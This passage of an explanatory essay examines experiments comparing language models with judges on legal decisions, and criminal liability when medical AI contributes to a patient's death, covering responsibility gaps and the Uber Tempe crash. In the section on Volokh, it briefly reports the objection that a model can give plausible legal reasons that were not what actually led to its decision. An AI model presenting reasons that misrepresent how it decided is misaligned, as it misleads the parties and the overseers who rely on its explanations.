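The judges upheld Vuković's conviction more often than Horvat's, by 45 percentage points. The precedent made no detectable difference, though law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had predicted that it would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's character or background.

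Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 students at elite American law schools, as they report in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2023). The students reacted in the opposite way to the judges, and so did GPT-4o:

| Who decided | Did the precedent affect the decision? | Did sympathy affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | Not detectably | Yes |
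| 91 law students | Yes | Not detectably |
| GPT-4o | Yes, strongly | No |

The human side of the comparison rests on only about 16 judges for each defendant, so a gap of 45 percentage points comes to roughly seven judges. According to a summary quoted by Bownds (2017) in *Decision-making*, Spamann and Klöhn were reluctant to draw strong policy conclusions and called for others to repeat the work. The finding on precedent has held up better than such a small sample would suggest. *Judges in the Lab*, which put a similar appeal to 299 judges in seven countries, found that precedent had a barely detectable effect.

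In the first version of their paper, Posner and Saran wrote that the model followed the law "more accurately than the judges did". That is questionable, because Spamann and Klöhn had deliberately chosen weak precedents. The prosecution could reply that *Vasiljević* was not trying to define aiding and abetting, and the defence that the man convicted in *Šainović* had been at the scene of the crime and had helped his own army. A careful judge could read either ruling and reasonably decide against it. The strong effect on GPT-4o may therefore mean that it gave a quotation in a brief too much weight.

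Another difference is that the judges were new to this law, while a language model's training data may have included the tribunal's real rulings and perhaps the 2016 study.

### Asking the model for sympathy

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They describe these attempts in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and they lightly edited. In one version they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule. In another they told it to consider sympathy. Its answers sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

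GPT-4o was arguably right to disregard remorse. Remorse is a common reason for a shorter sentence, but the appeal was about guilt, and no document in the file made remorse relevant to guilt. The test therefore shows that one model resisted an instruction to depart from the law, but not how it would behave in a sentencing hearing, where the law directs the judge to consider the offender's character.

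A much larger study found more flexibility, in that the models' decisions changed with their instructions. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with short written cases. In about 50,000 decisions, the models did not balance law against justice as people did. They largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more so than the humans.

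If that pattern holds in real cases, a court's mercy would depend on the wording of an instruction. Whoever writes it, perhaps a justice ministry official or a software company engineer, would set the balance between rules and justice for thousands of defendants without meeting any of them. Judges also differ in how strictly they apply rules, but they decide how strict to be while considering a particular case.

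### The follow-up with a newer model

In 2026 Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with a newer GPT model and a different kind of case, this time about choice of law, or which state's law governs a dispute that touches more than one state. Some states decide this with a rule, such as applying the law of the place where an accident happened. Others use a standard that leaves more to the judge, such as which state has the closest connection to the dispute. Federal judges had already decided the case in an earlier experiment.

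Posner described the results in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI applied the governing law correctly every time.

The researchers counted any departure from the law as a mistake, although a judge who applies a flexible standard may be using discretion that the law gives her. The judges departed from the law more often under the standard than under the rule, as one would expect if some of their mistakes were discretion, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model followed the law equally well under both. For technical questions like this, the result favours the model, because few people would want the choice between two states' laws to depend on which party the judge liked.

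Posner is unconvinced that the model's performance makes it a good judge. He points out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asks, "Would you want law students to be judges?" This objection is weaker than it sounds, because people distrust a student on the bench for never having managed a trial, questioned a witness or seen what a prison sentence does to a family. The war-crimes appeal required none of that experience, since the facts were agreed and the argument was on paper. Students may therefore have handled this appeal better than the judges did, even if they are unfit to be judges in general.

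### What consistency is worth

Equal treatment is the best argument for a machine judge. Vuković and Horvat had done the same things with the same knowledge, and the law gave no reason to convict one and acquit the other. A defendant who loses because a judge dislikes his politics suffers an injustice, and he cannot appeal against it if the judge leaves that dislike out of the written reasons.

A model's consistency is also easier to check than a judge's. Researchers can give a model the same case a thousand times with only the name and nationality changed. They can hardly do this with a judge, who would remember the case. Spamann and Klöhn could detect the effect of sympathy only by comparing many judges, and could not tell which judges it had influenced.

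But a model that ignores a defendant's nationality may still be inconsistent in other ways. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, on 500 questions from real cases. Each question set out the facts and both parties' arguments and asked who should win. When asked the same question again, the models sometimes chose the other party, even at the setting meant to remove randomness from their answers. The questions were hard, which may explain the contrast with the perfect score on choice of law. Developers have since replaced those models, and newer ones may be more consistent. A court would still need to test its model on hard cases, since those are the ones that go to appeal.

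Consistent answers can also be wrong. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, models answered more consistently than people and voted guilty in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent for humans. They shared the human participants' bias against White defendants. They also rated guilt as more likely when the alleged victim had reported the crime sooner, while the timing of the report hardly influenced the humans. If one juror has such a tendency, the other eleven may correct it, but a model used in every court would apply it to every defendant, and no other court would reach a different result that might expose it.

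Similar caution applies to *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), which compared sentences proposed by models with those chosen by judges. All the models' sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper takes this as a sign that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than humans, though it acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence.

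In an invented example, three judges impose two, four and nine years for the same crime, an average of five, and a model proposes five and a half. The model is closer to the average than any of the judges. But if the right sentence is three years, two of the judges were off by one year and the model by two and a half. Closeness to the average measures agreement with the profession as a whole, including any excessive harshness that most of its members share. The model's sentence would still benefit a defendant who would otherwise have received nine years.

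### Mercy and the circumstances of the case

The opposing view is that perfect consistency would remove something valuable, because rules are general and the people who write them cannot foresee every case. Suppose a court must reject any appeal filed after 30 days, and a man files on day 31 because he was unconscious in hospital on day 30. Most people would accept that as a reason to depart from the rule, and a judge who never made such exceptions would sometimes be cruel.

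The war-crimes experiment is a poor example of this kind of judgement. Horvat's regret and his later work for reconciliation might be reasons to punish him less, but the judges were deciding whether his supplies amounted to a crime. The two men also differed in nationality, so some of what Posner and Saran call sympathy may have been prejudice against Serbs. The judge in the hospital patient's case can write down why she made an exception, but the war-crimes judges left whatever moved them out of their reasons, so nobody could argue about whether it deserved any weight.

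Judges' departures from Virginia's risk scores were similarly mixed. They were lenient towards many young offenders but seem to have worked against Black offenders. Discretion allows both mercy and prejudice, and a judge may not always know which is influencing her decision.

One possible remedy is to write merciful exceptions into the law. If the law says that a court may excuse a late appeal when illness caused the delay, a strictly legalistic model can excuse it too. Legislatures often write such exceptions, which also help ensure that the next patient in the same position gets the same treatment. The remedy fails when nobody thought to list the important circumstance. Someone then has to notice that the case is unusual and decide whether the difference matters. Katz and Zamir's results suggest that the models they tested did this badly, because the models went from applying the rule to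 ignoring it with little in between.

What a judge can notice also depends on what reaches the court, and all these experiments gave the model a finished file. In a real hearing, a judge may ask a confused defendant why he missed a deadline, and the answer may not be in the papers. A chatbot could ask such questions too, as Doctronic's does before it renews a prescription, but the experiments on AI judges have not tested this. Their results provide little evidence about trials in which the facts are in dispute.

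Posner and Saran's summary suggests that AI could be useful where strict rules are desirable and emotion might cloud a judge's decision. They added their own comment there, saying they doubted there were many such cases. Their follow-up on choice of law seems to provide one. Tax calculations and filing fees are plausible others, though courts can do that arithmetic without a language model.

### A verdict as an act of blame

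All of this treats a judgment as an answer that can be more or less correct. The British philosopher Antony Duff instead sees a criminal trial as calling a person to answer to the community whose law he is accused of breaking. In his view, a guilty verdict blames the person in that community's name, as well as finding that he probably did it.

Whether blame is appropriate depends on who is blaming. A manager who falsifies his own expenses is badly placed to condemn an employee for doing the same, even if the accusation is true. On this view, a judge may condemn a thief partly because the judge lives under the same law and would have to answer for stealing. A language model does not live under any law, nobody can put it on trial, and it has no life in the community that a conviction could damage. Even if it estimated very accurately whether the defendant is guilty, its output would not be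 condemnation by anyone.

On this argument, even a perfect prediction would not be a verdict, so the argument does not weaken as models improve, unlike the complaint about lost mercy. One difficulty is that judges condemn on behalf of an institution, so a human official could adopt a machine's finding and pronounce it in the community's name. Duff's account gives a reason to object if the official merely signs the finding, because the defendant is entitled to an answer from someone who has considered what he said. But it does not obviously rule out an official who studies the finding and agrees with it.

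The tribunal in the experiment raises another problem for Duff's account, because its judges came from many countries and were not fellow citizens of a Yugoslav general. Someone who accepts the account could say that crimes against humanity wrong everyone, so the relevant community is humanity as a whole. That would allow a judge from any country and still exclude software. But it makes "the same community" so wide that shared citizenship no longer matters, and the only remaining requirement is that the judge be a person who can be called to account.

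Human judges do not always meet even that requirement in practice. American judges are immune from suits for damages, as Phillips learned in Nevada, and few face discipline. But a higher court can at least ask a judge for an explanation, and the judge can feel ashamed of a bad one.

Juries fit the argument better than judges do. The political theorist Sonali Chakravarti defends the jury as a way for ordinary citizens to take part in the state's power to punish and learn to use it responsibly. Unlike a strict rule-follower, jurors can acquit someone proven guilty by the evidence because they think a conviction would be unjust. Some juries have used the same freedom to acquit people who attacked members of a despised minority, so juries, like judges, can show both mercy and prejudice.

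Duff's argument is also limited in scope. Two companies that disagree over an unpaid invoice want to know who owes what, and neither needs the community to condemn the other. If we need human judges because courts assign blame, a machine could decide many civil disputes and nothing the argument protects would be lost.

### Judging the opinion by its persuasiveness

In his 2019 article "Chief Justice Robots", Eugene Volokh, the law professor who reported the Nevada case, argues that people should assess an AI judge by the opinions it produces, and that how the software arrives at them matters no more than what goes on in a human judge's brain. If expert readers who don't know who wrote the opinions find the AI's at least as persuasive as those of human judges, he sees no good reason not to use it as a judge.

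Posner's lecture includes the objection that a model can give plausible legal reasons that may not be what led to its decision. Volokh could easily reply that the federal judges had the same fault. Who the defendant was had a large effect on their decisions, but their opinions left this out and discussed precedent, which had no detectable effect.

That reply defends the machine but weakens the test somewhat. Each of the judges' opinions could have persuaded an expert reader without revealing the unequal treatment of Vuković and Horvat. Readers can judge the persuasiveness of a single opinion, but they can often detect bias only by comparing many. A court that adopted Volokh's approach would also need to change irrelevant facts while holding everything else constant, as Spamann and Klöhn did in a test that GPT-4o would have passed.

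*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes the more basic objection that any person or computer can put words on a page, but something more must make those words a legitimate act of legal interpretation. It argues that supporters of language models have not plausibly explained what that is. Volokh could ask what makes a human judge's interpretation legitimate. The usual answer is that she holds an office under the law, which a legislature could in principle give to a machine. Duff's answer is that she is a person who can be called to account, and a legislature could not turn a machine into such a person by passing a statute.

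A judge also has to be open to persuasion. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a judge who never changes her mind has not given the parties a hearing, but that a judge must also decide the case herself rather than always side with the better advocate. To measure persuadability in models, they took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had disagreed. They had various language models write arguments of differing quality for each side, then checked how far other models' decisions depended on which model had written the arguments.

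This matters for equal treatment because a model that favours the more skilful brief may treat Vuković and Horvat identically in other respects and still favour whichever of them can afford the better lawyer. Human judges are presumably open to the same influence, so a fair test would give the same briefs to human judges and the model.

### A right to a human judge

Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues that a fair trial requires a human judge. International human rights law entitles everyone to a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. The treaty does not specify that the tribunal must be human, but its drafters, writing in the 1960s, had no reason to specify this. Dal Verme argued similarly in Payalef's case, writing that a private company's software is not the judge the constitution guarantees.

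Lack of independence is a serious obstacle to using software as a judge, even if it proves competent and impartial. Human judges have secure posts so that a government cannot remove them for an unwelcome ruling. A company can change a model overnight, and a government that buys the model can ask for changes. The public might never learn that the model had changed. A state could reduce the danger by freezing the model and publishing every alteration, but it would have to create these protections from scratch.

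If people have a right to a human judge, they may be able to waive it. David Lat, a legal commentator who was about to contest a traffic ticket, writes that he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot". In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, he suggests a pilot scheme in which an AI judge decides minor cases if both sides consent, and either side can appeal to a human. This would meet most of Satterthwaite's concern as long as the consent is real. Defendants have less of a free choice if they can get an AI ruling today but must wait two years for a human judge.

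Posner would keep humans for the closest cases, in which the law supports either result. In his lecture he compared such a decision to tossing a coin, and said that a person should do the tossing so that others could argue about the result. This defence of human judgement is unusual because it rests on the losing side's ability to question, criticise and perhaps replace the person who chose, rather than on a claim that a human will choose better. It will not console a defendant who loses such a case, and it works only if the judge admits how close the case was.

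### The AI arbitrator and the Estonian robot judge

Judges already use AI as an adviser. According to the University of Chicago Law School's account of the lecture, surveys suggest that most federal judges use AI tools in some way, and one appeal judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He disclosed this, and the question did not determine the result. Other judges, including Richeri, have used AI to draft their reasons.

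The closest thing to a working AI judge is in arbitration, where parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association, a large arbitration provider, has built an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely on paper. The system drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it and signs the final award. The association's head is Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan. *All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026) recounts that her work on that court included reviewing complaints that lower-court judges had failed to consider key evidence.

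Construction disputes suit the system because the parties have consented, the outcome doesn't depend on whether a witness is believed, and the award says who owes money without condemning anyone. Whether the system improves on a human arbitrator depends heavily on how well an arbitrator reviews its drafts, because American courts can overturn an arbitration award only on narrow grounds. If an arbitrator signed a fluent draft without reading the contract, the review would be nominal and the loser would have little chance of getting the result corrected. The association could publish how often its arbitrators change the outcome the system proposes. A rate close to zero could mean that the drafts are excellent or that nobody is checking them, so the association would also need to slip some deliberately flawed drafts into the arbitrators' training and see how many they catch.

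The better-known Estonian "robot judge" never existed, though articles on AI in the courts still cite it as a fact. In 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing one to decide small claims of up to €7,000, with an appeal to a human. Estonia's Ministry of Justice later denied that it was developing any AI to replace judges, in small claims or elsewhere, and said that it was looking at ways to automate procedural steps.

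## Criminal responsibility when a machine's advice kills a patient

Even if human judges decide every case, they can convict only a defendant who is guilty. Critics predict that when AI contributes to a death, everyone involved will have done too little or known too little to deserve punishment. Three versions of a hypothetical death show where that prediction holds.

A 54-year-old woman with chest pain seeks help from an English hospital. The wall of her aorta, the main artery from the heart, has begun to tear, and she needs a scan and then surgery within hours. The hospital uses an AI system that estimates whether a patient needs the scan. She never gets one and dies that night, for one of these reasons:

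- The system wrongly advises against a scan, and the doctor follows its advice.
- The system rightly recommends a scan, and the doctor overrides it.
- The woman never meets a doctor, because the hospital lets its chatbot advise patients directly, and it tells her to rest at home.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Murder requires an intention to kill or seriously injure, which nobody here had. The realistic charge in England is gross negligence manslaughter, which the House of Lords defined in *R v Adomako* (1994), the case of an anaesthetist who failed to notice that a patient's oxygen tube had come loose. The prosecutor has to prove that:

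- The defendant owed the patient a duty of care.
- The defendant breached it, by an act or an omission. Failing to order a scan counts, because a doctor has a duty to treat.
- A reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death.
- The breach caused the death.
- The conduct was so exceptionally bad that it deserves criminal punishment.

Other countries draw the line elsewhere. German law punishes causing death by ordinary negligence, so more people would be at risk of conviction there.

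A prosecution can fail on causation even when no AI is involved. In *R v Broughton* (2020), a man had failed to get help for his girlfriend after she took a drug he had given her. An expert put her chance of survival with treatment at 90 per cent, and the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because that left a reasonable doubt about whether help would have saved her. If surgery saves four in five patients with a torn aorta, the same doubt could protect every defendant in the invented case.

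Compensation is much easier to obtain than a conviction, and a family can receive it in full even if nobody is convicted. A civil court needs to find only ordinary carelessness and that the woman would probably have lived with proper care. The hospital normally pays for its employees' negligence, so her family may not need to show that any individual behaved outrageously. A country can also make producers pay for defective products without proof of fault. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which apply from December 2026, extend this to software.

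### When the doctor follows wrong advice

In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) discuss a similar case, in which a doctor misses a cancer because the imaging software did not mark it. They apply what they call the principle of confidence, under which people who share a risky task, such as drivers or a surgical team, may each assume that the others are doing their part until there are clear signs that somebody is not. A doctor may likewise rely on a certified system, but has a duty to contradict it when she has serious, concrete doubts. She loses the right to rely on it if she uses it for an unauthorised purpose.

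On this approach, the doctor's guilt depends on what she could have known from the patient's symptoms. If the patient described a sudden tearing pain and had different blood pressure in each arm, both classic signs of a torn aorta, the doctor should have rejected the advice. If the symptoms looked like a pulled muscle, the doctor had little reason to reject it.

Verdicchio and Perin acknowledge that a doctor can notice signs of error only if she checks the system's conclusion, which is the work that relying on the system was supposed to save her. For opaque machine-learning systems, they suggest that she should reach her own diagnosis even if nothing looks wrong. Since many current diagnostic systems are opaque, that exception could cover most of the cases the principle was meant to settle.

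Dratsch's experiment would help the defence, because wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. The radiologists were doing test readings, but a prosecutor would still struggle to describe a mistake as exceptionally bad if most experts made it too.

English law may also favour a doctor who barely reviewed the case. In 2017 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of Honey Rose, an optometrist who had failed to examine images of the back of a boy's eyes. The images would have revealed signs of the condition that killed him five months later. The court held that the risk of death must be foreseeable from what the defendant knew at the time, not from what she would have known if she had done her job. A doctor who approves the AI's advice without opening the file could make the same argument. It might fail here because chest pain is itself a warning, unlike a routine eye test,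 but it could protect a doctor who only nominally reviews the case of a patient with milder symptoms.

The people behind the software are harder still to convict. Verdicchio and Perin list six parties involved in one program that looks for brain malformations, among them the scanner's manufacturer, the researchers who chose the measurements, the programmers and the doctor. A deep learning system also involves the people who set the network's structure and those who supply its training data. A fault by any of them could hide a disease. Verdicchio and Perin accept that proving a causal link between each person's conduct and the patient's injury would be very difficult.

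A developer could still be guilty if they had concealed test results showing that the system regularly missed torn aortas. A hospital manager could be guilty if he kept using it after two earlier deaths. In both cases, the crime would be exposing patients to a danger the defendant knew about, so prosecutors would not need to explain what happened inside the network.

Companies and hospital trusts in England can commit corporate manslaughter if the way they organise their work causes a death through a gross breach of duty and senior managers play a substantial part in that breach. The penalty is mainly a fine. Health and safety law is broader. Under it, a court can convict an employer for exposing people to an avoidable risk, without proof that the risk caused the death.

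### When the doctor overrides correct advice

If the software displayed a warning and the doctor dismissed it, the case against the doctor becomes stronger, and the developer is no longer under suspicion unless the software's design made the warning easy to miss. Rose's defence would be of little use to the doctor, because the danger was shown on the screen and a log probably records when the doctor dismissed the warning.

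But a doctor may have good reason to doubt a warning that turns out to be correct. Suppose that only one in 50 of the system's alarms about the aorta is right. A doctor who dismisses an alarm will be right 49 times out of 50, although she should still weigh an unnecessary scan against a possible death. Her reasons matter more than the outcome. If she examined the woman and wrote down why a tear was unlikely, she may have been mistaken without being grossly negligent. If she closed the alert unread, a jury might convict her. A manager who had ignored complaints about floods of false alarms could share the blame.

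Experiments with mock jurors suggest how laypeople would judge such a doctor, although they concern civil liability. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, gave about 1,300 American adults a short account of a patient suing a radiologist for missing an abnormality. Some read about a brain bleed and others about lung cancer. The researchers varied what the AI had found and whether jurors learned its error rate. These are the shares who thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care:

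| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it; only 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it; half of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. When he disagreed with the AI, the share of jurors who sided against him was 17 points higher for the bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when he used no AI. Telling jurors about false alarms removed that increase for the bleed but had much less effect for the cancer. In a later experiment by the same group, jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's answer, which gives hospitals another reason to record an independent first reading.

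In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults judged a doctor's choice of treatment. Accepting an AI's advice to give standard care reduced the doctor's perceived liability. Rejecting its advice to depart from standard care gave no similar protection.

These participants read a brief summary and answered alone, whereas a real jury hears experts, receives instructions from a judge and deliberates. A criminal jury must also be sure of guilt, so the percentages cannot predict conviction rates. They do suggest that doctors have a legal motive to defer to AI, even where their own judgement might help the patient.

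### When no doctor takes part

If the patient dealt only with the chatbot, the prosecutor has no doctor to charge. The chatbot cannot be charged either, since criminal law applies only to people and organisations. The prosecutor would then look at whoever decided to let it advise patients with chest pain without supervision.

The decision to remove the doctors could be criminal. If the hospital's own tests had shown that the chatbot sent home one in ten patients who had a torn aorta, and a manager removed the doctors anyway to save money, he would have known about a serious and obvious risk of death. If careful testing had found no such problem, his decision might have been reasonable, and perhaps nobody would be guilty. Contract terms cannot settle whether anyone is guilty, and the terms Utah negotiated with Doctronic concern who pays for an injury.

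Under English law, the likely results are:

| Possible defendant | Doctor follows wrong advice | Doctor overrides right advice | No doctor takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Guilty only if the warning signs were plain | Possibly guilty if she had no good reason | None to charge |
| Hospital manager | Guilty only if he knew of the danger | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty if he ignored known dangers |
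| Developer | Guilty only if they hid or ignored a deadly fault | Not guilty | Guilty only if they hid or ignored a deadly fault |
| Hospital or software company | A fine is possible | A fine is possible for the hospital | A fine is most likely here |

Doubt about whether surgery would have saved the woman could defeat any of the manslaughter charges, but not a health and safety charge.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

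When careful people deploy a careful system and a patient still dies, there may be nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, introduced the term "responsibility gap" for such situations. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues in these steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.
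2. The makers of a learning machine cannot fully predict or check what it will do, because its behaviour comes partly from its training and surroundings.
3. Often no human can supervise it, either because it works too fast or knows more than the supervisor, or because supervision would cost too much.
4. Society will not give up such machines, since simpler ones cannot do the work.
5. Some harm will therefore occur over which nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible.

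One of his examples is a program that detects lung cancer in biopsy images and is intended for poor rural areas without an experienced pathologist. He notes that requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose. Using the chatbot in the invented case without supervision may be similarly justified if no doctor is on duty at night. If a doctor is available and the hospital merely wants to save money, the lack of supervision is a choice for which managers can be held responsible.

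The weakest step in Matthias's argument is the link between control and prediction. A hospital may be unable to predict which patient its chatbot will fail, but it can know from testing that the chatbot fails three in every thousand. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. Yet criminal negligence is often about statistical danger. A court can convict a drunk driver for taking a risk even though he did not know whom he would hit.

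Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that continue to learn while in use. Much medical AI stops learning before release and changes only when its maker issues an update, so a hospital can test the version it will use. Testing does not reveal every error, but it leaves people with more control than they have over the adaptive lifts and robot pets in his examples. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, Matthias linked closing the gap to tackling companies such as Google and Apple, a political remedy that assumes somebody powerful could answer for the machines.

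### Danaher's retribution gap

Strict liability and insurance can fill a gap in compensation, but they do not give an angry family anyone who deserves punishment. In 2016 the legal philosopher John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, built an argument on that difference:

1. When an agent causes harm, people want to blame and punish it, or someone responsible for it. Many philosophers think they are right to do so.
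2. As robots take on more work, they will cause more harm.
3. People will therefore want to punish the robots, or the manufacturers and programmers behind them.
4. In many cases neither will deserve it.
5. A desire for punishment without a deserving target is a retribution gap.
6. The spread of robots will therefore create such gaps.

He supports the opening premise with the psychological claims that people readily see agency behind events, will punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves the punishers somewhat worse off, and tend to match punishment to blame. The claim that robots will cause more harm could hold even if they are no worse than people. A system that makes half as many mistakes per patient as doctors but handles ten times as many patients will make five times as many mistakes in total.

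Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Danaher doubts that robots have the beliefs and intentions that blame requires. He argues that their makers will often neither intend nor recklessly risk the particular harm, and that in a large team each member would bear very little of any remaining blame. He holds that mere negligence is not enough for this kind of blame, a standard that roughly matches the English requirement of gross negligence. He also says blaming the makers may sometimes be right.

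The argument for a retribution gap mentions manufacturers and programmers, but in a hospital other people decide how to use the machine. A manager who lets a chatbot handle chest pain without a doctor may be a suitable target for blame even when the programmer is not. The gap is therefore narrower than the argument suggests, although it remains when everyone took reasonable care.

Danaher considers closing the gap in criminal responsibility by holding company executives responsible for their robots' actions, in roughly the way military commanders are responsible for their troops. Executives would know the rule in advance and have a reason to be careful. But he warns that such rules can clash with people's sense of who deserves punishment. It would seem odd to imprison an executive over a patient's torn aorta if that executive had taken every precaution.

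The law could also act against the machine itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares this to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's funds or stop its software. That might help with ownerless systems, but a hospital's chatbot has an owner. Verdicchio and Perin would let regulators suspend, reprogram or destroy dangerous software purely to prevent harm, but they see no point in blaming it, because nobody would regard the death as the software's own act.

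### Whether the gap exists or matters

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that new technology creates no gap in responsibility, because responsibility is a flexible set of practices that people can adapt. They can demand explanations, correct faults and assign duties for the future, even where nobody deserves the full blame for what happened. His argument is persuasive about accountability in general, but it is less helpful to a criminal court, which cannot adapt its standards after a death in order to convict someone.

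Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges the pessimists to say more clearly when gaps occur and to explain why a gap would be bad. The invented case supports his first challenge, since there were several other people to investigate even though the doctor was not guilty. As for the second, societies already live with deaths that nobody deserves punishment for, such as those from an unforeseeable reaction to a drug. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem.

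The wish to punish may deserve less weight. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) makes a debunking argument, which tries to weaken confidence in the intuitions on which Danaher relies by explaining where they come from. If the argument succeeds, the family's anger is still real but gives the state no reason to find a culprit. Danaher has since argued that some gaps may be welcome, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

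The worry is that managers may take less care if they know that nobody will be convicted, because punishment also deters. That danger is greatest when ignorance is a defence, because a hospital then has a reason not to test its software. A duty to test software before use and record the results would make ignorance itself a breach. Verdicchio and Perin's emphasis on control and diligence points towards such a duty. It bases responsibility on duties that people had before the accident, so a court does not need to trace how the machine reached its answer.

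### A claimed proof of impossibility

A recent paper maintains that in some systems no set of duties can work. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, divide responsibility for an outcome into shares and set four conditions:

- Only those who helped cause the outcome can have a share.
- Nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- At least one share must be more than trivial.
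- The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies to feedback loops in which people and programs respond to one another. Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest such loop and *Λ* the lowest autonomy score of any program in one. The score multiplies two fractions: how often the program acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Under the model's assumptions, no member can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *Λ*. The shares can then add up to at most *n*(1 − *Λ*), which is less than 1 whenever

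*Λ* > 1 − 1/*n*

Some responsibility then belongs to nobody. More oversight or auditing cannot fix this unless it also reduces the programs' autonomy.

The paper's hospital example does not reach that point. With one doctor and two programs in the loop, the threshold is 0.667, and the autonomy score is only 0.175. Those scores are assumptions. The researchers tested the theorem on 3,000 artificial systems and say that this checks the model's consistency, not whether it describes real systems.

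Real hospitals probably fall well below the threshold too. In Utah's trial, reviewing doctors disagreed with about 15 per cent of the AI's decisions. If that roughly reflects how often the AI acts outside what they would approve, its score cannot exceed 0.15, while even a loop of two has a threshold of 0.5. The theorem does not apply to one-way review, in which a doctor accepts or rejects the AI's output and the AI does not respond. Nor does it apply to a chatbot used without a doctor, unless the patient counts as the human in the loop.

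The theorem has deeper problems in criminal law. It can assign shares of responsibility to programs as well as people. If all three members of the hospital loop could foresee the outcome equally well, two-thirds of the responsibility would fall on software that no court can punish. The conditions would be satisfied, but the family would still face something like Danaher's gap. Criminal guilt also does not come in shares that add up to 1, because two people whose gross negligence contributed to one death can both be fully guilty.

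The limit on foresight is the most doubtful condition. Under it, a drunk driver who had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone on his way home, and did, could bear no more than 0.001 of the responsibility. The conditions would then fail for an ordinary crime with no AI involved. The paper avoids this result below its threshold by assuming that the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, which is not true of most rare accidents.

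### When the nearest human takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries about the opposite, that courts and the public will find someone to blame too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and its makers at the expense of a person who had little control over it.

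One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the plane. Blaming them is accurate but incomplete, because automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions and then returned control to them in an emergency.

A death in Tempe, Arizona, shows how criminal responsibility can work when a person supervises a machine. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the crash, Vasquez had been looking at her phone.

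The investigators also found serious faults at Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

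Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of her death. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

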